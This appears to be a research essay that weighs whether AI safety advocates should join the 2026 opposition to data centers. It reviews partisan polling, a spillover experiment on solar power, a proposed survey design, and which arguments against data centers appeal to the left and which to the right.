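Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that people became more supportive of a moderate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. AI safety groups might therefore gain from a disruptive campaign against data centers as long as people could tell them apart from the campaigners, which a joint rally would make harder.

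### Data centers and solar power

GoodPower, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, ran the nearest spillover test that involves data centers. Technology companies buy a lot of solar power for their data centers, and some solar supporters worried that this would make solar unpopular. GoodPower's chief executive, Leah Qusba, described the experiment in an October 2026 interview with Heatmap News, *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers*.

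The survey began with ordinary polling questions. It then described a data center planned for the respondent's community and varied the details, including whether it would run on gas or renewable energy. Some people read that the company would cover all its own electricity costs and guarantee that local rates would not rise. Others read about benefits for residents, such as rooftop solar panels or home batteries.

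Only the rate guarantee and the benefits for residents raised support for the data center. Whether it ran on solar or gas made no significant difference. Linking solar to data centers didn't make people like solar any less, a result Qusba described as "zero spillover".

This is relevant to AI safety because it tests one assumption behind the fear, that a controversial subject hurts whatever is associated with it. Data centers are about as controversial as anything in local politics, yet the association did not hurt solar. AI safety might do even better, since it would be associated with opponents of data centers, who hold the more popular position.

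But solar was much better protected than AI safety would be, because people know what a solar panel is and most already like solar power. In March 2026, GoodPower and the polling organization NORC surveyed 1,376 U.S. residents for *Americans' Attitudes toward Solar Energy* and found that solar was the most popular form of energy, with majority support even among Republicans.

The experiment also tested a different kind of association from the one that worries AI safety advocates. Data centers are unpopular in both parties, so linking them to solar gives Republicans no reason to think solar belongs to the other side. Linking AI safety to Sanders or to an environmental group might give them a reason to think that about AI safety. Solar may face the same danger, which GoodPower's result doesn't rule out. Heatmap News has separately considered what would happen if communities turned against clean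 energy because they associated it with Democrats.

"Zero spillover" is also a strong claim, and Qusba gave no sample size or margin of error for it in the interview. A small experiment can miss a drop of several points. GoodPower wants people to like solar, which is another reason to see the figures before relying on the result.

In Climate Power's February 2026 poll, *NEW POLLING*, voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points and opposed those powered by fossil fuels by 16. GoodPower's own polling questions produced a similar preference for solar, but it disappeared in the experiment, when people judged a specific project. People are bad at predicting what would change their minds. Researchers studying AI risk would have the same problem if they polled Republicans on whether an environmental ally would put them off AI safety.

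GoodPower's survey also suggests that opinions about AI already influence opinions about data centers. Qusba said that feelings about AI were the top driver of opposition to data centers, and that these feelings were spread evenly across Democrats, Republicans and independents. Maura Austin, a behavioral scientist at the University of Virginia, similarly thinks that people who worry about AI taking jobs or disrupting the economy are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (WVTF public radio, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, 2026).

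If they are right, many voters connect the two subjects without help from AI safety groups, and refusing an alliance wouldn't prevent that. But the evidence for this is weaker than experimental evidence would be. The randomized experiment in the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared types of local investment that companies might offer, and did not vary what people heard about AI. Also, a voter who dislikes both AI and data centers may be worried about jobs and have no opinion on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

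### How to test the fear directly

No published experiment seems to have paired warnings about AI risk with an environmental ally, or compared the effects of hearing them from different parties. The closest is probably *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which Americans read about candidates from one party or the other using AI deceptively. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, about 41 percent supported an immediate, temporary stop to the development and use of powerful AI systems, which is a lot of support for such a drastic measure. But the experiment varied which party misused AI, so it doesn't show whether people would reject a warning about AI because of the party giving it.

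A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would show everyone the same short warning about losing control of advanced AI, from the same AI safety group, and vary only the company the group keeps:

- One third would read the warning alone.
- One third would read that the group was campaigning with an environmental organization for a moratorium on data centers.
- One third would read that it was campaigning for the same moratorium with an association of conservative farmers and landowners.

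Everyone would then say whether they support an AI law unrelated to data centers, such as a requirement that outside experts test the most powerful AI models before release. The question would be about such a law rather than the moratorium because the fear is that support for other AI laws would fall.

The main result would be the change in support within each party:

effect of the environmental ally = support with that ally − support with the warning alone

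If the environmental ally lowered Republican support from 60 to 55 percent and raised Democratic support from 70 to 72 percent, the effects would be −5 and +2 points, and the party gap would grow from 10 points to 17.

The survey would need about 1,500 Republicans in each of the three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Zhang had 1,536 Trump supporters, split between two groups. Detecting a fall to 50 percent would take fewer than 400 per group, so a much smaller survey could still rule out a drop that large.

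Two additions would make the test more realistic. Some participants could also read an attack calling the alliance a socialist or environmentalist scheme, since real opponents would criticize it. Researchers could also interview everyone again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasted. Nicholson's results suggest another version, with Sanders in place of the environmental organization and a Republican critic of data centers, such as Hawley, in place of the farmers.

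If Republican support fell by the same amount with either ally, the data center campaign itself would be the cause, and finding conservative partners wouldn't help. If it fell only with the environmental organization, AI safety groups could still join the campaign but would have to choose their partners carefully.

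## How far do Democrats and Republicans differ on data centers?

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers in every 2026 poll that compares the two parties, usually by 12 to 24 points. In most of those polls, a majority of Republicans also opposes having a data center nearby.

Numbers like these can support nearly opposite descriptions. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more "politically polarized" in six months. In August, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who helps run surveys at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, called data centers "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue" in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026). Long and Blaeser were describing the distance between the parties,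 while Levendusky was describing which side most people in each party are on.

### The polls

The table covers the main polls that reported results by party, plus one from December 2025 for comparison. Gallup (2026) interviewed adults by phone, and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers registered voters who answered online. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers adult citizens. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) and an academic survey in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cover all adults.

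Two polls are not directly comparable to polls that report the share of each party opposed. Politico and its pollster, Public First, split people by their 2024 vote instead of their party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) and BTW Media. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports Heatmap's poll, which Embold Research carried out, as *net* opposition, the share opposed minus the share in support. The gap between the parties in net opposition is about twice as large as the gap in opposition alone, because it counts both the extra Democratic opponents and the extra Republican supporters.

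Figures are the share opposed unless marked otherwise. A dash means the pollster's written summary has no party percentages.

| Poll and date | Sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, Dec 5–10, 2025 | 1,520 registered voters | Building data centers in your local area | 36% support | 24% support | 47% support | 23 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar | Adult citizens | New data centers in your area, with a neutral option | 49% | – | – | – |
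| Gallup, Mar 2–18 | 1,000 adults | "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research, Apr 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | Building data centers in your local area (two wordings) | 65% | 73–76% | 53–55% | 18–23 |
| University of Virginia, June | About 3,200 adults | "construction of a new data center in your local area" to support AI | 65% | Majority | Majority | – |
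| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun 16–Jul 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Same as in spring | 61% | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Politico, July, from Washington Examiner and BTW Media | Americans, by 2024 vote | A data center within three miles of your home | 41% | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |
| Pew Research Center, Jul 20–Aug 9 | 10,548 adults | Not too or not at all comfortable with a new data center in your area | 60% | 68% | 54% | 14 |
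| The Conversation, August | 1,000 adults | Building data centers in your community | 65% | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Heatmap, mid-August, from TechRadar | 2,045 registered voters | Building a data center near your community | 75% | 75 net | 43 net | 32 net (about 16) |

Most of the differences between these gaps could be chance. Suppose about 300 of Gallup's 1,000 respondents belonged to each party. The margin of error on the gap would then be

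1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 300) ≈ 7 points,

or about 9 points once we allow for Gallup's weighting. The true gap in March could have been anywhere from about 3 points to 21. Pew's sample is ten times larger, so its 14 points is probably the best single estimate.

### Same side or opposite sides?

In the same March survey, Gallup asked in almost the same words about building a nuclear power plant nearby. 
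Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans were opposed. That 14-point gap is close to the 12-point gap on data centers, but 56 percent of Republicans favored the nuclear plant, while majorities of both parties opposed a local data center. A Republican candidate who opposes a local data center therefore agrees with most Republican voters, unlike one who opposes a nuclear plant.

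Democratic and Republican majorities disagree about whether global warming has already begun. The gap between the parties on that question is 54 points, more than four times the gap on data centers.

Republicans oppose data centers less strongly than Democrats do. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. In the fall, 69 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they disliked political leaders who support building data centers locally, compared with 49 percent of Republicans. Another 38 percent of Republicans neither liked nor disliked such leaders. Republican politicians who favor data centers therefore have some room to keep that position and perhaps to persuade their voters.

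The parties are also further apart on the environmental impact of AI data centers. Gallup found that 56 percent of Democrats but only 27 percent of Republicans worried about it "a great deal". Among Democrats, as many worried a great deal as were strongly opposed. Among Republicans, strong opponents outnumbered those who worried a great deal by 12 points, so many opponents must have had other reasons. Still, 59 percent of Republicans worried at least a fair amount, and the parties agree much more on this than on global warming.

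Arguments about the environment appeal much more strongly to Democrats than to Republicans. A coalition that relied mainly on them could still keep some of its Republicans, since Gallup also found that 52 percent of people who were not worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center.

### What moves the gap?

Whether a poll asks about local or national construction can change whether most Republicans support data centers, but it has little effect on the gap between the parties. In December 2025, Change Research found that 56 percent of Republican-leaning voters supported building data centers nationally and 47 percent supported building them locally. Among Democratic-leaning voters, the figures were 33 and 24 percent. The gap was 23 points on both questions.

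By April, 47 to 52 percent of Republicans still supported building data centers nationally, depending on the wording, while more than half opposed building them locally. Some Republicans evidently want data centers built in the country, but not near where they live. These voters could support a county ban and still reject a national moratorium like the one Senator Sanders proposed, so polls about local data centers probably overstate Republican support for his bill.

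National opinion may have changed since. In late August, 51 percent of Americans said building new data centers was bad for the country and 20 percent said it was good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). But people can think data centers are bad for the country without wanting to ban them.

Support also falls as data centers get closer to home. In April, Change Research found that 36 percent of voters supported them nationally, about 25 percent in their local area and about 17 percent on property near their home. Yet in Politico's July poll, only 41 percent were opposed, the lowest figure of any summer poll in the table, even though the question was about a data center within three miles. Another 24 percent supported it, and about a third took neither side. Among Trump voters, 34 percent supported it and 33 percent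 were opposed.

The likely reason is that people often avoid taking a side when a poll makes that easy. The clearest evidence comes from February and March, when 71 percent of adults in Gallup's poll were opposed but only 49 percent in Annenberg's were. Gallup recorded 3 percent with no opinion. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30 percent took neither side. Gallup also used phone interviews and Annenberg mostly online ones, which may explain part of the difference. *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026) reports a Fox News question that found 70 percent opposed and 30 percent in favor, with no other answers recorded.

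A neutral option probably also makes the party gap look larger, because lukewarm opponents are the most likely to choose it, and they make up a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats. In Gallup's poll, 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats were only somewhat opposed. If all of them had chosen a neutral answer, the gap would have been 17 points instead of 12. Annenberg's poll found a gap of 15 points, which is between the two.

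Mentioning AI makes little difference to how many voters oppose data centers. Change Research told some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI, and others only that they store information and process data. National opposition was 55 percent with AI in the question and 51 percent without it, and the differences for local construction were minimal.

Republicans and Democrats took opposite sides on having a data center in their community when a poll described data centers favorably. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, education, telehealth, streaming and smartphones. Sixty percent of Republicans then favored having one in their community, while Democrats opposed it by 49 percent to 39. Competition with China also appeals to some Republicans. In June, Noble Predictive Insights asked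 whether competing with China was worth the strain that data centers cause. Among Trump voters, 44 percent said it was not and 41 percent put China first, while Harris voters said it was not by 63 percent to 19, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026).

Neither poll asked a comparison group a plain question, so they don't prove that the description changed anyone's mind. But they fit an explanation from Charles Franklin, who directs polling at Marquette Law School in Wisconsin. In Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, he said that data centers "don't have a partisan friend" and that voters had heard a very one-sided debate, which moves opinion more than a two-sided one does. If he is right, Republicans may oppose data centers partly because they have seldom heard someone they trust argue in favor.

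It is less clear whether surveying registered voters instead of all adults matters. Opposition to local construction was 65 and 75 percent in the 2026 polls of registered voters, and between 60 and 71 percent in most of the polls of adults. These results overlap too much to suggest a large effect. How a pollster treats independents may matter more. Gallup found 74 percent of independents opposed, about the same as Democrats, while Annenberg's summer poll found 53 percent opposed, about the same as Republicans. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so its party figures describe broader groups than Gallup's.

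### Which Republicans are more opposed?

Two polls seem to disagree about which Republicans are more opposed to data centers. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder) reports that the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found that 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, the program's director, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart in which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. But a Politico poll in February found that Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were more supportive of data centers than other Republicans. The Politico story, which Viral Trends Report (2026) reposted, described some Republicans as breaking with Trump over the issue.

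Both findings could be true, because "conservative" and "MAGA" are different labels. Someone can be very conservative about land and local government without feeling much loyalty to Trump. People who call themselves MAGA have chosen a label that refers to Trump, who has promoted data centers, so we would expect them to be friendlier to the industry. Another Politico poll partly supports this explanation. E&E News reported that people's views "swing noticeably" when they hear data centers associated with Trump.

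Timing may also explain some of the difference. Politico's poll came out before the steepest fall in support, while Teirstein and Yoder reported Yale's figures in June. Trump's supporters may have changed their minds later than other Republicans. Small samples could also contribute, since both comparisons divide one party's respondents into smaller groups.

Pew's August survey, the best check on Yale's result, found that conservative Republicans and moderate or liberal Republicans were about equally likely to be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area (54 and 55 percent). Conservatives were slightly more likely to be very comfortable with one (12 percent versus 7 percent).

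One possible reason for Yale's result is that moderates had paid less attention to data centers, since people tend not to oppose things they have never heard of. In Pew's survey, 15 percent of moderate or liberal Republicans had not heard of data centers, compared with 9 percent of conservative Republicans, and the difference may have been larger earlier in the year. On this evidence, ideology is a poor predictor of which Republicans oppose data centers. Loyalty to Trump may be a better one, but the MAGA comparison would have to be repeated to confirm that it still is.

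Democrats are much more divided by ideology than Republicans are. Pew Research Center found that 81 percent of liberal Democrats were uncomfortable with a local data center, compared with 58 percent of conservative and moderate Democrats. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between the parties, and conservative and moderate Democrats were only 4 points from Republicans. Most of the party gap therefore comes from liberals, who are also the most likely to join an environmental group. An AI safety advocate who met data center opponents mainly through such groups could overestimate how liberal the opponents are.

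### Rural voters

Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center, and 39 percent of them are in counties that have none now. If rural areas welcomed data centers, the industry could avoid much of the opposition by building there, and the fight might divide Republican places that want them from Democratic places that don't.

In polls, rural adults are about as wary of data centers as other adults. Pew found that 60 percent of rural adults were uncomfortable with a new data center nearby, compared with 63 percent in suburbs and 57 percent in cities. Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural areas. The share of rural adults who said that data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 32 percent in January to 50 percent in August (Kennedy 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

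In Heatmap's August poll, rural voters opposed local data centers by a net 63 points, compared with 65 for independents and 43 for Republicans. Many rural voters are Democrats or independents, so a pollster would need to divide Republicans by where they live to find out whether rural Republicans are more opposed than other Republicans.

Living close to a data center hardly affects people's views. Pew found similar opinions among people who lived near one and people who didn't, and Levendusky told WHYY that people near to and far from proposed sites were equally opposed. This weakens the argument that opposition will stay bipartisan because people can judge the noise for themselves. Most opponents seem to rely on news, conversation or their electric bills. Bills give people some direct experience, but people need a news story or a politician to connect a higher bill with a data center.

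### Did the gap widen during 2026?

Repeated polls that keep the same question are the only good evidence on this, and they don't agree.

Politico's polls suggest that the gap between the parties widened between January and July. Opposition to data centers rose from 33 to 53 percent among Harris voters, and the Washington Examiner reported that animosity had grown faster among Democrats than Republicans. Support fell from 36 to 22 percent among Harris voters and from 45 to 34 percent among Trump voters, so the gap in support grew only from 9 to 12 points.

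In Change Research's polling, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on building data centers nationally was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April, so it seems to have stayed the same or grown slightly.

In Pew's surveys, however, the gap between the parties narrowed on whether data centers are bad for the environment, the subject where we would most expect it to grow. In January, 50 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, according to Pew Research Center (2026). By August, Kennedy reported, the shares were 62 and 47 percent, which reduced the gap from 19 points to 15. But a survey by the Associated Press and NORC found that concern about the environmental impact of AI in general had risen mainly among Democrats. In September, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half in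 2025, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

The partisan gap on building data centers probably widened by a few points, though it may not have widened at all. Overall opinion changed far more. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to local data centers rose from 42 percent of voters in August 2025 to 75 percent a year later. In Change Research's December poll, 47 percent of Republican-leaning voters supported a local data center, probably more than opposed one. By April, more than half were opposed. Republicans had moved onto the same side as Democrats, which is the opposite of what happened with climate change.

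People have nonetheless begun to connect the issue with parties. In October, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). In the same poll, 44 percent named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. This is some evidence that the public sees opposition to data centers as left-wing, although fewer than half of Americans see it that way, and many Republicans oppose data centers regardless.

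Many Democrats campaigned against data centers before their party won the November elections, but by election day this had not pushed Republicans to the other side. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, even as they voted mainly for Republican candidates. Big majorities of all voters were opposed in every Senate battleground. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll that put national opposition at 76 percent.

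Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found no reversal in overall public opinion about two weeks after the election. In mid-November, 57 percent of likely voters opposed local construction, up from 52 percent in July, and 35 percent supported it. But voters had had very little time to react to the election, and the overall figure could hide Republicans and Democrats moving in different directions. Change Research or Pew could provide a better test by repeating their questions in 2027 and reporting the results by party. If Republicans start supporting data centers again, they will probably do so first on national construction, which about half of them still favored last April.

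## Which arguments against data centers appeal to the left and which to the right?

Emissions and environmental justice are mainly left-wing arguments against data centers. Democrats also make most of the conservative-sounding arguments, such as local control and objections to tax breaks. Water matters to ranchers and Republican officials as well as environmentalists.

An argument can lean toward a party because the party's politicians and activists make it more often, or because its voters respond to it more. There are many anecdotes about who makes each argument but much less evidence about which voters respond to it, because pollsters who ask why people oppose data centers rarely publish the answers by party. The ratings in this table are therefore best guesses.

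| Argument | Usual guess | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Left | Left |
| Environmental justice | Left | Left, though nobody seems to have tested it on voters |
| Billionaire power | Left | Mostly left, with a conservative version about "Big Tech" |
| Farmland | Right | Shared |
| Property rights | Right | Right, but it can also favor data centers |
| Local control | Right | Shared |
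| Tax breaks for big companies | Right | Shared, and prominent among Democrats in 2026 |
| Secret deals | Right | Probably shared |
| Electricity bills | Shared | Shared, though the parties may blame different people |
| Water | Shared | Shared |
| Noise | Shared | Probably shared |
| Jobs | Shared | Shared, but common on both sides of the debate |

### What opponents say in their own words

An August 2026 survey by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centers. Writing in The Conversation, the researchers say they also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

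Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, and Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports the answers. The New York Times and Siena University asked likely voters about their concerns in September, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The three polls grouped answers differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

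| Kind of reason | Gallup, April | UMass, August | Times/Siena, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, water or environment | 50% resources, 16% pollution | 28% | 32% |
| Quality of life or local impact | 22% | 15% | 21% |
| Distrust or dislike of AI | 14% | 13% | 18% |
| Money and work | 12% AI replacing workers | 10% utility costs | 9% economy and jobs |
| Regulation of AI | – | – | 10% |

Resources and the environment come first in all three polls, but "environment" covers both water, which worries people in both parties, and emissions, which mostly worry Democrats. The UMass researchers, for example, counted one person's fear of "draining our water reserves" as an environmental concern. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that opposition to data centers is basically environmentalism.

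None of the three sets of reasons is broken down by party. In the UMass survey, Republicans made up roughly 30 percent of the opponents and Democrats 47 percent, judging by each party's share of the sample and its level of opposition. A reason that 28 percent of people gave could therefore be very common or very rare among Republicans.

How pollsters ask also affects which reason looks most important. Only 10 percent of people in the UMass survey brought up utility costs. But in a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Shares that high usually mean people chose from a list. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) similarly found that 59 percent would think about higher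 energy or water prices if someone proposed a data center nearby, and 50 percent about environmental harm. Most people seem to recognize higher bills as a concern when prompted, but not to think of them first.

Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats, had its pollster interview 5,428 people between January 30 and February 3 for Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). People saw two randomly chosen problems with data centers and picked the more concerning one. Utility costs won 64 percent of their match-ups, and energy consumption won 59 percent. An average problem wins half the time, so utility costs worried people more than most other problems did. The test doesn't show how many people worry about their bills, or whether Republicans and Democrats ranked the problems differently.

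### What Reddit users argue about

People who post online choose their own subject, unlike survey respondents. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers, along with more than 102,000 comments. The posts cover more than a decade, up to January 2026. An AI model classified about 31 percent of the posts as against data centers, 12 percent as in favor and the rest as neither.

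Software then sorted the 243 opposing posts into groups with similar arguments:

- Forty-three percent were about scarce resources, mainly water and electricity.
- Thirty-four percent were about disputed or secretive approval of projects.
- Thirteen percent were about political opposition, including calls for a pause in construction.
- Eight percent were about who benefits from data centers and who pays for them.

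None of these groups is about AI risk. The political posts stood apart from the rest, and their most typical words included "bernie", "sanders" and "pause". They also drew the most attention. Seven posts containing the phrase "bernie sanders" collected about 60,000 upvotes and comments, more than the posts containing any other phrase the researchers measured. In the comments, however, people mostly discussed power plants and cooling systems. Most opponents were writing about water, power and local approvals, although the most popular posts alone would make opposition to data centers look like Sanders's project.

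The percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers told the AI model to count any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposition, which probably inflated the largest group. The software also sorted the AI model's explanations of the posts rather than the posts themselves. Koyama and colleagues describe the second group as about secrecy, but the words that distinguished it were "city", "planning", "tax" and "land". Some of the posts were about projects in Canada. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and the study includes no information about their politics.

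### Emissions, environmental justice and billionaires

Emissions are the most clearly left-leaning argument, since climate change deeply divides the parties. But most opponents don't seem to have emissions in mind. "Climate change" was one of the most distinctive phrases in Reddit discussions up to 2024, but in 2025 phrases about cooling, water use and power plants replaced it. When the University of Virginia asked people why they felt as they did about data centers, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

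Climate groups still have reasons to talk about emissions. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for Climate Power, describes voters as "deeply receptive" to local data centers that run on clean power. That preference disappeared in GoodPower's experiment, so arguing about emissions may be a poor way to win over the general public, whether or not it also puts off Republicans.

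Environmental justice is the idea that poor and minority communities should not bear more than their share of pollution. Slade, Stockton and colleagues make this argument in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* about Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Memphis data centers they accuse of poisoning "majority-Black communities". They write for More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, and the argument's vocabulary comes from the left, but we can't infer from that how Republicans would respond. A conservative town might have much the same complaint about a rich company polluting people with little political power, but would probably describe it differently.

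The argument about billionaire power has spread further to the right. A Guardian editorial praised Democrats for campaigning on costs that fell on residents "while the gains went to tech billionaires", according to The Week's *Data centers*. Brendan Steinhauser, who managed Republican Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign, made a similar complaint to Nazzaro and Frazin about "Big Tech oligarchs". Steinhauser now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, so he isn't a typical Republican on AI. Still, a conservative can share the left's resentment of technology companies' power without wanting the government to redistribute their wealth, as Sanders's bill would.

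### Farmland, property rights and local control

The argument that data centers take up land is more rural than Republican, and environmental groups have their own reasons to make it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reports that many residents of Saline, a rural community in Michigan, opposed a data center because they feared losing farmland. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also drew attention to the Saline protesters and the farmland at stake. In Georgia, Democrat Peter Hubbard won a seat on the commission that regulates the state's electric utility. He heard from voters that data centers were "sucking up the water, the electricity, the land", according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

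Property rights arguments are harder for the left and right to share, and they don't always favor the opponents. They helped unite farmers against carbon dioxide pipelines, but a data center developer can usually buy its site from a willing seller. A conservative neighbor may think the noise or the loss of well water violates their property rights, while another conservative may think a farmer should be free to sell. The argument works best against power lines or pipes that a data center needs across other people's land.

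Local control has support well beyond the right. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, opposes massive data centers in the state and argues that "towns have a right" to turn them down, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The article also reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, even though the gap between the parties was unusually wide at 30 points. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said "everybody's got a hometown" to explain the agreement between the parties.

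In Blue Rose Research's survey, 55 percent agreed that data centers "will be built regardless of input from local communities", and only 27 percent thought that communities would have a say. Asked whom they trusted more to protect communities from data centers, respondents chose their governor in 66 percent of match-ups, Democrats in Congress in 48 percent, and the Trump administration in 44 percent. People who want their town to decide may object to a national moratorium because Congress would be deciding for them, even if they like the result.

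### Tax breaks and secret deals

Small-government conservatives have long objected to tax breaks for favored companies, but in 2026 some of the loudest objections to tax breaks for data centers came from the left. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that Pete Maysmith, president of the environmental group League of Conservation Voters, accused Ohio's Republican senator Jon Husted of voting for "massive tax giveaways". Alexander McCoy, a Democratic strategist, predicted "the end to favorable tax breaks" in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Hubbard's voters in Georgia also complained that data centers were "not really paying any taxes".

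A conservative may oppose tax breaks for data centers because the government is picking winners, while a progressive may oppose them because the money could have gone to schools. Both could vote for the same repeal, which makes tax breaks a good subject for a coalition. However, tax revenue is also a selling point for data centers. In Verasight's poll, 27 percent of people said they would think about more tax revenue. People in a county that gets a lot of tax from its data centers would probably find the objection to tax breaks less persuasive.

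Objections to secrecy have little to do with party. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not learn which company is coming until late in the process. One of the most popular posts in the Reddit study complained that "no one knows who is using" a huge data center in Wyoming. In Common Dreams, left-wing critics have attacked secret agreements, and conservatives who distrust officials could easily do the same.

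The demand for openness is popular among voters overall. In July, Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for rules on AI. Forty-two percent said that data centers have benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. Another 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent thought communities should support it. The most popular answer combined disclosure with stronger rules, so we can't tell how many people cared about secrecy itself.

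### Electricity bills, water, noise and jobs

Higher electricity bills are probably the argument against data centers that would best keep both parties in a coalition. People in both parties object to households paying more for electricity for the benefit of large companies. Steinhauser, a conservative campaigner, mentioned "the rising price of energy" alongside the oligarchs. Lori Lodes, a progressive campaigner who runs Climate Power, said that data centers "really defined affordability" for voters.

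Agreement about rising bills could still break down over who is to blame. UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Americans thought utility costs had recently gone up. Among people who had noticed price increases of any kind, 53 percent held Trump most responsible and 20 percent blamed large corporations. Republicans and Trump voters mostly blamed someone other than Trump. Republicans can more easily join a campaign against data centers that accuses the utility of overcharging families than one that accuses Trump of raising their bills.

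Water is the argument that people seem most likely to assign to the wrong political side. Clayton Tucker, a Democrat, credited his win in the race for Texas agriculture commissioner to ranchers and farmers who feared that data centers would drain their water supplies, according to The Week. His explanation doesn't prove why people voted for him, but Republican officials raise the same concern. TechRadar reported that Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor, objected to the effect on land and water and raised the possibility of not having "water to drink".

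In Utah, Republican Senate president Stuart Adams asked the investor Kevin O'Leary to cut a 40,000-acre project beside the shrinking Great Salt Lake by 75 percent. O'Leary agreed to roughly halve it and return excess water to the lake, according to News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. Where water is scarce, people can care about it without considering themselves environmentalists. Campaigners could lose this broader appeal by treating water as one item on a list of climate demands.

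Noise is also likely to bother neighbors whatever their politics, though pollsters seldom report it separately. Gallup grouped it with air, water, light and heat pollution. In the UMass survey, one respondent worried about quality of life listed noise, energy and the look of the site together. Noise is a strong reason to object to a nearby data center, but people who live far from one have little reason to care about it.

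Supporters of data centers talk about jobs more than opponents do. In Gallup's poll, 55 percent of supporters cited job opportunities. At a planning meeting in Westfield, Massachusetts, about a hundred trade workers came to support a data center and two dozen protesters came to oppose it. A carpenters' union organizer called the work "family-sustaining", according to WAMC's *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* (2026).

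Opponents mostly worry about the jobs that AI might replace, rather than construction jobs. Sanders's bill offers something to both opponents and construction workers, but its promise of union jobs won't help carpenters during a moratorium, when there are no data centers to build. The jobs argument may therefore divide unions and environmentalists on the left before it divides Democrats from Republicans.

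### The argument that gets people to act

Most people who dislike data centers never go to a meeting or call a legislator. In *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Transcend Media Service, 2026), Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, describes a randomized trial it ran to find out which of AI's harms move people from concern to action. It tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people, on subjects including job losses, surveillance and biased algorithms. Environmental harm was the most effective argument and human extinction the least.

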